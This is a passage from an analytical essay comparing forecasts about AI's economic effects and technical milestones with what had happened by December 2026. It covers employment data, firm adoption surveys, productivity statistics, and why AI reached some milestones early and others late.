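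In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, said that AI would fully automate most tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months, a deadline that falls between February and August 2027. AI already searches case law, sorts documents and drafts contracts, which is much of what paralegals and junior lawyers do. But courts hold a licensed lawyer responsible for every filing, and judges have fined lawyers who submitted citations that a chatbot had invented. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects almost no growth in paralegal jobs up to 2034, so employment may be levelling off about a decade after Frey and Osborne put the chance of automation at 94%.

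### Programmers and other young workers

Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, said in 2023 that there would be no programmers in five years. That forecast runs until 2028 and looks likely to fail as worded, even though AI now writes most of the code at some companies. But Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues found that by July 2025 employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers' employment had held up.

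"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" used payroll records covering millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. It ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do, then compared young people in the most exposed jobs with people of the same age in the least exposed ones. After adjusting for problems that affected a whole company, it found that employment in the most exposed group fell by 13% relative to the least exposed group. A newer Stanford study, with payroll data up to June 2026, again found weaker employment among young workers in exposed jobs, largely because companies were hiring fewer of them. The newer study presents its results as descriptive and doesn't claim to measure AI's effect.

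Other researchers have found little or no effect on employment, earnings or hours. In June 2026 Yale's Budget Lab reported no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment or unemployment. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out an average effect of more than 1% on earnings or hours two years after chatbots arrived.

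These results are compatible because the studies cover different groups. The Yale study covers workers of all ages. If young people in highly exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their number would lower total employment by only 0.26%, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. The Danish study compares employed people who use chatbots with those who don't, so it provides little evidence about graduates who weren't hired.

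It is less clear that AI caused the decline among the young. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and their job advertisements began falling in mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, as interest rates rose. Adjusting for how well each employer was doing doesn't fully rule out over-hiring as the cause, since a company with too many junior programmers would stop hiring programmers but keep its receptionists. Call centres had no comparable boom in junior programmers, so the similar weakness in employment there is some evidence that AI contributed.

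In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He gave no probability, and the forecast is not due until May 2030. The declines measured so far are far smaller. Grading the forecast will require counting jobs that companies never advertised as well as those they cut.

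## Business results of generative AI

Companies can profit from AI without cutting jobs, by selling more or by spending less on suppliers. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, banks, consultancies and executives have forecast large gains from generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). By late 2026 companies had changed less than their own managers had expected, but the best-known forecasts for whole economies are not due until the 2030s.

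### The forecasts and their dates

The most quoted forecasts come from three organisations and date from 2023. Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, published theirs in March, the consultancy McKinsey in June, and Gartner in October. Gartner also made the call-centre forecast for 2026.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | AI adds just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth | Ten years after adoption becomes widespread | Not yet due |
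| Goldman Sachs | Annual global GDP rises by 7% | "Eventually" | Not yet due |
| McKinsey | AI adds $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion of value a year | No date | Impossible to grade |
| Gartner | More than 80% of enterprises have used generative AI | 2026 | Probably met for large companies |
| Gartner (2024) | Companies drop at least 30% of generative AI projects after a trial | End of 2025 | No public count |

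The ten years in Goldman Sachs' forecast for labour productivity (output per hour of work) begin with "widespread adoption", which the economists didn't define, though people often quote the figure as if they began in 2023. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* later gave a date for the first effect, and The National (2023) reports that the bank expected AI to add no more than 0.1 percentage points to US growth until then. If the ten years start in 2027, they end in 2037. In Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, Briggs repeated that a big effect would come only once companies used AI in their regular work. Goldman Sachs therefore forecast small gains up to 2026.

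McKinsey estimated the total value of 63 uses of AI if companies adopted them, but gave no year for reaching it. Its scenarios for when technology could automate half of today's working time range from 2030 to 2060.

### How many firms use AI

The official US figure for AI use by businesses comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys them every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% had, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The bureau then started asking about AI use in "any of its business functions", which raised the figure to about 18%, a larger increase than the previous two years of growth had produced.

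By early October 2026, 24.6% of American firms were using AI, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Most firms are tiny, so this average understates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 40.7% among those with 250 or more employees and 23.3% among those with one to four. Later figures may not be comparable, because an executive order renamed AI and the Census Bureau has had to ask about "Super Intelligence" since 19 October.

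Other surveys show far higher rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports the results of putting the same questions to nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through the countries' central banks. Overall, 69% of firms used AI. Among American firms, the share was 78%, more than four times the Census figure for the same months. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports a figure of 89% from McKinsey's latest survey.

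Part of the gap comes from the questions, since the executives could select robotics or machine learning for data processing as well as using language models to generate text, which only 41% of firms did. Yotzov and colleagues also point to differences in who responds. Census respondents are typically not executives and may not know what the whole firm uses. Paid internet surveys, which is how they describe McKinsey's 2025 survey, can attract people who pretend to be executives.

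McKinsey's figure meets Gartner's 80% forecast, but the Census figure for larger firms falls short. Gartner set a low bar by counting any enterprise that has used a generative model or application even once, so the forecast has probably come true for large companies.

### How much they use it

The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. More than a quarter never used it at work, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. American employees reported about 1.8 hours. Since 1.5 hours is less than 4% of a 40-hour week, even doubling what people got done while using AI would raise their total output by less than 4%. Use is growing quickly, though. The average for British executives rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in under a year.

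Hours of use will become a worse measure as agents spread, because an agent can work for hours on a request that took two minutes to type. Tinkoff and colleagues instead asked whether companies had moved beyond trials. Among organisations that use AI, 44% were expanding it across the enterprise in mid-2026, up from 38% a year earlier. For agents, the share rose from 27% to 40% at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue but stayed at 22% at smaller ones.

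In November 2026, economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that the pace of AI adoption depended more on firms than on the technology. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) describes use so far as "wide but shallow", which is consistent with all of these surveys.

### Profits and jobs

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some of their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. About 6% credited it with 5% or more of profit and also called its effect significant. This share had not grown either, even though more companies had moved past trials.

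Yet 80% of the respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive. Some are probably mistaken, like the programmers in METR's first trial who felt faster while AI was slowing them down. Others may save time without increasing their company's profit. If an analyst finishes a report by Thursday instead of Friday, profit rises only if the company sells something the analyst made on Friday, or manages with fewer analysts.

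Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had changed their employment over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The answers were almost the same two years earlier.

The four-country survey covers a longer period and also asks about the future.

| Country | Firms using AI | Effect on jobs, past three years | Effect on productivity, past three years | Expected effect on productivity, next three years |
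|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 78% | −0.09% | 0.24% to 0.29% | 2.3% |
| UK | 71% | −0.14% | 0.24% to 0.29% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | +0.07% | 0.24% to 0.29% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | +0.32% | 0.49% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | About zero | 0.29% | 1.4% |

About nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on jobs or on productivity, which the survey defines as sales per employee. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity nearly five times as much in the next three years as in the past three. They also expected it to cut employment by 0.7%, with the largest cuts in the UK (1.4%) and the US (1.2%). British firms planned to make about two-thirds of their cuts by hiring fewer people. American employees, asked the same question, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

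These averages are rough because executives chose from five broad answers, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every effect above 5% as 7.5%. About 12% of firms expected a productivity gain that large. If those firms gained 15%, the average would be 2.3% instead of 1.4%. Large gains at a few companies could therefore push the actual average above the executives' forecast, even if all other firms gain nothing.

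The forecast runs to around the end of 2028. It deserves to be taken seriously because the same panels have predicted their own sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately. But AI's effect on sales is harder to measure than sales themselves, because companies have no record of what they would have sold without AI.

### When managers' forecasts came due

In McKinsey's summer 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their total workforce over the coming year. In its 2026 survey, only 14% reported that it had.

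| Effect of AI on the organisation's workforce | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Expected for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |

The two surveys had different sets of respondents, but Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both. The second survey began just over nine months after the first closed, so it missed the end of the forecast year, but a few late cuts can't account for a gap this size.

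The respondents overestimated job increases as well as decreases, so they seem to have expected AI to change their organisations faster in general, rather than just being too gloomy about jobs. After this miss, an even larger share, 39%, expected cuts in the following year. If the same proportion of these expectations comes true, about 17% will see cuts. This is only a starting point for a forecast because agents have improved so much since the summer of 2025, but managers' announcements of future cuts still warrant a discount of about that size.

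### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

In August 2025, news outlets around the world reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had produced no return. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences.

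The 95% is a share of all organisations, including those that never ran a pilot. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had reached the pilot stage and 5% had put one into successful use, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. General chatbots did much better, with 50% of organisations running a pilot and 40% succeeding, or four out of five of those that ran one.

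Success was also judged by opinion: a tool counted if users or executives said it had clearly helped productivity or profit, and the researchers didn't check anyone's accounts. If the 5% is based on the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them, and with three the true rate could be from about 1% to 16%. People who attend AI conferences also aren't typical managers. NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, the kind of product the report recommends.

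Better surveys support the more modest claim that most firms have seen no measurable financial effect so far. But 37% of McKinsey's respondents report some profit from AI, and many of the firms that report none have hardly used it, so they should not be counted as failures.

### Sales by the AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ended 2025 with combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion, while their customers were still waiting for results. The median forecast in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed was $16 billion, just over half that amount.

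The forecasts were too low partly because their starting point was out of date. The survey listed the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion a year, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year. It grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling from the correct starting point, to $19.2 billion, would have been far too low a forecast.

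AI companies' revenue is the best evidence that generative AI is useful to businesses, since customers who got nothing from it would presumably stop paying. It is weaker evidence of large gains, because that revenue is a cost to customers and some of it replaces other spending. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, a fifth of respondents said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of operating costs, and nearly a third said theirs had built software with AI coding tools instead of buying it.

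The $30.4 billion in revenue is also only about 0.1% of US GDP, and much of it comes from abroad. Even if every customer were American and got benefits worth three times what they paid, the total benefit would be about 0.3% of US GDP, which is too little to see in national statistics. Sales can therefore beat every expectation and still have almost no visible effect on the economy.

### Acemoglu's calculation

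Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 how much AI could raise productivity. The gain equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by their value, times the average cost saving on those tasks. If tasks that make up 5% of all costs become 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 0.5% less.

The table works through Acemoglu's main inputs, slightly rounded, and a hypothetical set for an economy in which AI spreads faster and does more.

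| Step | Acemoglu | Faster spread |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 40% |
| Share of these where using it pays within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Tasks affected | 4.6% | 20% |
| Labour cost saved on these tasks | 27% | 50% |
| Total cost saved, with labour at 53% of costs | 14.4% | 26.7% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 5.3% |

Roughly doubling three of the inputs raises the result about eightfold because the inputs are multiplied together, so economists who accept the formula can still disagree widely about the result. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of Europe that uses the same framework and arrives at 1.1% in only five years.

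The result is total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, whereas Goldman Sachs forecast output per hour. Output per hour grows more than total factor productivity because firms also invest more as productivity rises. Dividing the result by labour's share of costs roughly converts it to output per hour, which rises 1.2% over ten years with Acemoglu's inputs and 10% with the faster inputs. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points a year would add up to 16%. To reach 16% with the cost savings in the right-hand column, AI would have to affect about a third of all tasks.

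Acemoglu's inputs look low from late 2026. The 27% is the average from two early experiments, in which AI helped people write documents and helped customer service staff. AI agents can now do far more than the tools in either experiment. The 23% comes from a study of when it pays to automate visual inspection, which has little to do with language models. The formula also counts only savings on existing work, so it leaves out new products and any faster research, which might matter more in the long run. In Acemoglu's favour, people who use AI for an hour and a half a week can't yet be using it for a large share of their tasks, and early experiments tend to pick tasks that suit AI.

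The disagreement may be settled before 2034. American executives expect AI to raise sales per employee by 2.3% over three years, nearly twice the gain that Acemoglu's inputs imply over ten years. If AI produces even half the gain executives expect in those three years, Acemoglu's estimate is very probably too low.

### Why gains may come late

Some economists think productivity statistics will understate the benefits of AI at first. In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve", in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity and then raises it.

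Suppose a company's 100 workers make 100 machines a year. The company moves ten workers to redesigning its processes around AI, and output falls to 90 machines. Measured productivity falls 10%, even though the ten workers are doing valuable work. National statistics record a new machine tool as investment but mostly omit a better procedure or a retrained employee. Two years later, all 100 workers are making machines again, and they produce 115 a year. The statistics now overstate the improvement because they didn't count the redesign work as investment.

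Electric motors are the usual precedent for slow gains from a new technology. Factories gained little from them until owners rebuilt their plants around many small motors instead of one central shaft, which took about three decades. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity but note that economies have always absorbed such technologies slowly. Goldman Sachs similarly wrote in 2023, in *AI investment forecast to approach 200 billion globally by 2025*, that businesses would have to spend heavily on equipment and training and reshape their processes before seeing gains.

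McKinsey's data fit this argument fairly well. Nearly three-quarters of the companies that profit most from AI have fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. However, the first group has only 92 respondents, and well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and profiting from AI.

Proponents of the J-curve argument can use it to excuse any disappointing result. The argument also predicts a dip in productivity, but American productivity has been rising. Most firms probably haven't reorganised enough to cause a dip, in which case the delay so far is ordinary slow adoption. The J-curve also describes only the timing of the gain, and doesn't make the eventual gain any larger than Acemoglu's formula would give for the same inputs.

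*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) suggests a test that could count against optimistic claims about AI and productivity. If AI is raising productivity, industries that can use it most, such as finance and information, should pull further ahead of construction and hotels. Productivity does grow faster in the industries that can use AI most, but the trends in all groups have stayed fairly steady. The paper also explains that savings on single tasks may not add up because other steps hold the work back. Faster coding has produced few extra software releases for much the same reason.

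### National productivity

US output per hour grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and at an annual rate of 4.9% in the quarter itself, the fastest since 2020. These revised figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. The bureau's first estimate for the year, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower. That revision is three times the most that Goldman Sachs expected AI to add to a year's growth before 2027, so it would be hard to tell from these figures whether AI had produced a gain of that size.

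Productivity growth of 2.4% isn't unusual. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the recent improvement mostly started before generative AI spread, and that AI's contribution appears small so far.

*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the economist Philip Luck of CSIS, a Washington research centre, offers another explanation for the rise in productivity. Companies kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let the number shrink, so the same output took fewer hours. Growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had held on to the most workers. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted where hours growth slowed or where productivity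 growth sped up. Adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment, total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

The latest figures still fit this account. Over the past year output grew by 2.6%, about its average since 2019, while hours worked hardly rose. By contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year during the internet boom of the late 1990s. But CSIS has detailed industry data only up to 2024, before companies had useful AI agents, so its analysis can't rule out a more recent effect.

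AI also raises GDP through data centre construction, which counts as output whether or not the models help anyone. Soto and colleagues find that such investment has contributed meaningfully to US growth since 2025, though imported equipment offsets much of it. Company statements don't help much in separating this effect from any gains from using AI. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but they have a strong incentive to do so.

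Economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have bet $400 on US productivity growth, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Brynjolfsson wins if growth averages more than 1.8% a year over the 2020s, and Gordon wins if it doesn't. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year so far, so it would have to average less than about 0.8% a year through the end of 2029 for Gordon to win. Brynjolfsson will probably win, though this may be largely due to gains that began before most companies had used a chatbot.

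## What separates the late milestones from the early ones

Each of the usual explanations for late milestones fits some cases but not others. Slow adoption by companies, for example, may explain why AI has hardly changed national productivity, but it can't explain why nobody has shown a program that beats the best Angry Birds players. The table compares five milestones that came early with ten that came late, were only partly met or remain unmet. Many of its entries, especially the success rates, are rough judgements.

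| Milestone | Outcome by December 2026 | Cheap automatic check? | Plentiful data or simulation? | Success rate needed | Handwork? | Depends on other people, firms or regulators? | Seriously attempted? | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | About 25 years early | Yes, with formal proofs | Yes | Moderate | No | No | Yes | Surveyed researchers |
| Solve a famous open mathematics problem | Weaker form, 24 years early | Yes, with formal proofs | Partly | Very low | No | No | Yes | Surveyed researchers |
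| Write simple algorithms in Python | 3 to 5 years early | Yes | Yes | Moderate | No | No | Yes | Surveyed researchers |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 4 years early | No | Yes | Moderate | No | No | Yes | Surveyed researchers |
| Outrun people over 5 km | 2 to 6 years early | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Moderate | No | No | Yes | Surveyed researchers |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | Probably overdue | Yes | Yes, if a lab builds it | Moderate | No | No | No | Surveyed researchers |
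| Fold laundry at a shop employee's speed | Overdue on the 2016 date | Partly | No | Moderate | Yes | No | Yes | Surveyed researchers |
| Do phone banking as well as a person | Overdue on the 2016 dates | No | Partly | High | No | Yes | Yes | Surveyed researchers |
| Web agents in mainstream use | Overdue | Partly | Partly | High | No | Yes | Yes | Investors |
| Agents that "join the workforce" | Partly met | Rarely | Partly | High | No | Yes | Yes | Company head |
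| AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code | 4 to 9 months late | Mostly | Yes | Moderate | No | No | Yes | Company head |
| 20,000 Waymo taxis | Overdue | Partly | Not for rare events | Very high | No | Yes | Yes | Companies |
| Thousands of Optimus robots working at Tesla | Overdue | Partly | No | High | Yes | No | Yes | Company head |
| No need to train radiologists | Overdue | Partly | Yes | Very high | Partly | Yes | Yes | One researcher |
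| Staff cuts that managers expected by mid-2026 | Under half happened | No | Partly | High | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Managers |

Two of these properties sort the cases better than the others. Sorting by how easy the results are to check misplaces three of the fifteen: open-ended questions, Angry Birds and Anthropic's code. Sorting by whether the forecast came from a survey of researchers also misplaces three: Angry Birds, laundry and phone banking. Handwork clearly applies to only two of the ten late milestones, and lack of effort clearly applies to only one. These cases can disprove the claim that one cause explains everything, but they can't be used to measure how much each cause matters because they aren't a random sample.

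### Training by trial and error

Easy checking matters because AI companies now train language models partly by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. For example, a model that has already learned from text writes several solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer. A program checks each answer and scores it 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The training program then adjusts the model to make the steps in the better solutions more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

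In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues trained a model this way without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also started writing longer solutions and rechecking its steps, which nobody had taught it to do.

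The method compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

*A* = (*r* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

Here *r* is a solution's score, and *A* determines how strongly the training favours it. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is +1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries would learn something from only about 1.6% of groups of 16. Trial and error therefore works best on tasks that a model can already do occasionally and can attempt very many times.

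Mathematics and code suit this method well. A computer can check 10,000 numerical answers in about a second, run tests on a program, or use the proof checker Lean to verify every step of a formal proof. A robot that folds 40 shirts an hour would need 250 hours to make 10,000 attempts, and a person or a program would still have to judge the results.

Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task's results are to check, the easier it is to train AI on that task. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of just passed or failed. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), adds that the AI must be able to start again after each attempt. It can easily retry a mathematics problem, but not a phone call after a bank customer has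 hung up.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and nearly all of these are easy to check. This is partly circular, because benchmarks that are hard to check seldom become popular. Programming contests are better evidence, because they were designed to test people. An OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 world finals for university teams, and a later one beat every human at AtCoder, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. But AI doesn't always succeed on problems whose solutions are easy to check. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that generates and tests huge numbers of candidate solutions, made progress on 23 of 67 mathematics problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).

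### Where cheap checking fails as an explanation

Angry Birds is the obvious exception. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists games alongside mathematics and code as suitable for this training, because a program can check who won. Automatic checking makes the training possible, but somebody still has to pay for it, and no leading lab is publicly known to have done so for Angry Birds.

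The surveys' other late game tasks (Go, 20-minute Atari and random games) fit the explanation better than they seem to, because they all limit practice. When results are easy to check, a program can practise far more than a person, and these limits remove most of that advantage. Julian Togelius of New York University found that people still learn unfamiliar video games much faster than any AI model, according to NYU's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games*.

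Open-ended questions are an exception in the other direction, since no program can mark the answers reliably. Models learned to answer them mainly by imitating the enormous amount of text on the web. Developers can also train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions to score the first model's answers. When Guo and colleagues added this kind of training, their model's score on a test of user preferences rose from 62.1 to 87.6.

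*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports experiments that make the boundary even less clear. A model trained by trial and error on mathematics gained 24.4 percentage points on a programming test, although its training questions included almost no programming. Another model, trained on chat and judged by a second model, scored 79.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for the one trained on mathematics with an answer key. Some skills therefore improve without an answer key of their own. The quality of open-ended answers depended much more on how the model was trained.

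Imperfect checks may help explain why web agents were late. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the automatic checkers of three web benchmarks with a more careful one, and finds that they passed more than 20% of the attempts that the careful one rejected. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of tasks, and a checker passes all of these and a fifth of the failures. The checker would then pass 36% of attempts, and an agent trained on these scores would get 44% of its rewards for failed attempts.

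### Data and the cost of failure

Data and simulation explain why the robot half-marathon came early even though it was a physical task. Robots can practise running in simulation, but simulators handle cloth and fingers much less well. Plentiful data didn't make radiologists unnecessary, however, because reading scans is only part of their job.

Much of the delay in radiology, driverless taxis and phone banking comes from the high success rate these tasks require. A task can tolerate a lower success rate per attempt if failures can be quickly detected and discarded. For example, if a model finds a valid proof in 1% of attempts, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one valid proof, which the proof checker Lean can identify. A driverless taxi can't discard a failed trip, so it has to succeed on nearly every one.

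Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that reliability has improved much more slowly than ability. His team tested agents built on models that three leading companies had released over about two years. He reports in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team counted an agent as reliable if it gave consistent results, coped with small changes, recognised its own failures and avoided irreversible damage.

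Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes tasks. Waymo's cars fit this rule because they handle a high-stakes task without supervision but can only drive. The agents tested came out before the strongest models of late 2026, so the limit may already have changed.

People can make up for an unreliable agent by checking its work, but checking costs money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) therefore treats automation as requiring both that a machine can produce the work cheaply and that a person can verify it affordably. If a lawyer needs five hours to write a brief and four to check one, a free draft saves at most an hour.

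None of this accounts for laundry. A badly folded shirt costs its owner a few seconds, and robots are still too slow.

### Moravec's paradox

The best-known explanation for slow progress in robotics is Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks people find hard are easy for computers and vice versa. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. He argued that animals have been evolving to see and move better for around a billion years, so people do both without noticing the difficulty. Abstract thought, in his account, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because people are still bad at it.

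Moravec's paradox fits a world in which AI matches the best Putnam entrants before a robot can fold shirts as fast as a shop assistant, but Narayanan considers it neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly objects that people remember the surprising cases and forget the rest.

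This kind of selection can reverse the true pattern. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks are easy for both people and machines, 40 are hard for both, 10 are hard only for people and 10 are hard only for machines. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then +0.6. If researchers discuss only the 20 tasks on which people and machines differ, they will see a correlation of −1.

Narayanan also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved sharply around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that advance already existed when Moravec was writing, but researchers hadn't yet tried running them on graphics chips. Narayanan suspects that the real limit on machine reasoning is the lack of ways to check its results. AI can play millions of chess games and learn who won, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and quickly find out which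 were good.

The cases here mostly support Narayanan. Running is as old a skill as any in Moravec's evolutionary argument, yet robots mastered it earlier than forecast. Phone banking is late even though it doesn't require a body. A narrower claim, that robot hands are still hard to build, simulate and train, has held up well so far, but it doesn't depend on a theory of evolution.

### Capability, products and adoption

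Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different explanation for late milestones that depend on organisations. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and divides its progress into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations, laws and professions adapt. Each stage has its own speed, and the last takes decades. Narayanan thinks this last stage hasn't really started even in software, where coding agents spread early.

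Some of the delays occur because developers can't find out how a system fails until it is used in real conditions. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra summarizes this idea of Narayanan's using the examples of driverless cars and travel-booking agents. Collecting those failures takes time, and customers may not want to be the test subjects.

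Brooks also distinguishes the speed of research from the speed of deployment. He calculates that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he calls very fast for any complex technology. Waymo's fleet has been growing by nearly 100% a year, though from a small base and for a much shorter time. AI deployment can therefore be fast by Brooks's standard and still fall far short of companies' forecasts.

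Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts support the distinction between capability and its effects. In 2021 Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, published a detailed story of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about social effects mostly went in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo has conceded the second point.

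The argument fits radiology best, because payment rules and insurance would limit the use of even a perfect model. It also fits the small gains businesses have seen so far. It doesn't apply to laundry or Angry Birds, because those milestones don't depend on any organisation adopting the technology. It fits programming less well, since one company's developers doubled their merged changes in ten months.

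Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is also hard to disprove, because someone could describe nearly any rapid change as early adoption instead of the final stage. They admit that it strikes many readers as almost a tautology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption is often slow, but objects that the pair use these points to play down AI's impact. The objection is fair, because a change that takes thirty years may still be unlike anything before it.

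### Announced deadlines and survey medians

The forecasts for all five early milestones in the table come from researcher surveys. Only three of the forecasts for the ten late milestones do. The other seven come from company leaders, investors, managers or one researcher speaking at a conference. Much of the apparent lateness therefore depends on the choice of forecaster.

Tesla's taxis are an extreme example. In October 2025 Elon Musk said the company would have 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year. By November the target had fallen to about 60, double the existing fleet, and Brooks could find no sign that Tesla had reached even that. The researchers surveyed in 2022, by contrast, were far too cautious about several tasks. When Alexander graded their forecasts about a year later, AI had already reached nine milestones before their median dates, and the respondents had given eight of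 these less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. No milestone could have been late yet, because the earliest median date was 2024.

Surveys have biases too. Alexander mentions Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away, because that sounds neither naive nor hopeless. Respondents who choose a date because it sounds reasonable may predict manual skills too early and mathematics far too late.

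The comparison also mixes who made the forecast with what they forecast. The surveys mostly asked what a leading lab could build, while the companies forecast products and fleets, which depend on more people and come later. Driverless trucks show both differences. Aurora missed its own start date, but the surveyed researchers' date of 2027 is still ahead. Announced deadlines probably account for most of the very long delays in the table, but they can't account for the delays on laundry, Angry Birds or phone banking.

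### The case that delays are short

People who expect AI to transform the economy soon can reply that most misses on software were small. AI began writing 90% of Anthropic's code four to nine months later than forecast. Events in the AI 2027 scenario have been happening at 70% to 90% of the forecast pace, and at 75%, something forecast two years ahead arrives only eight months late. Lists of things AI can't do have also tended to go out of date within a year. Several milestones that looked like failures at the start of 2026 have since arrived at least in part, including robots that fold clothes in strangers' homes, Tesla taxis without a supervisor and models that read whole CT scans.

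This argument is strong for test scores and software but weaker as a general rule. An average delay can include only milestones that have been met, so it leaves out the worst cases. Waymo's target of 20,000 cars is already more than four years overdue, and the Angry Birds milestone is about six years overdue.

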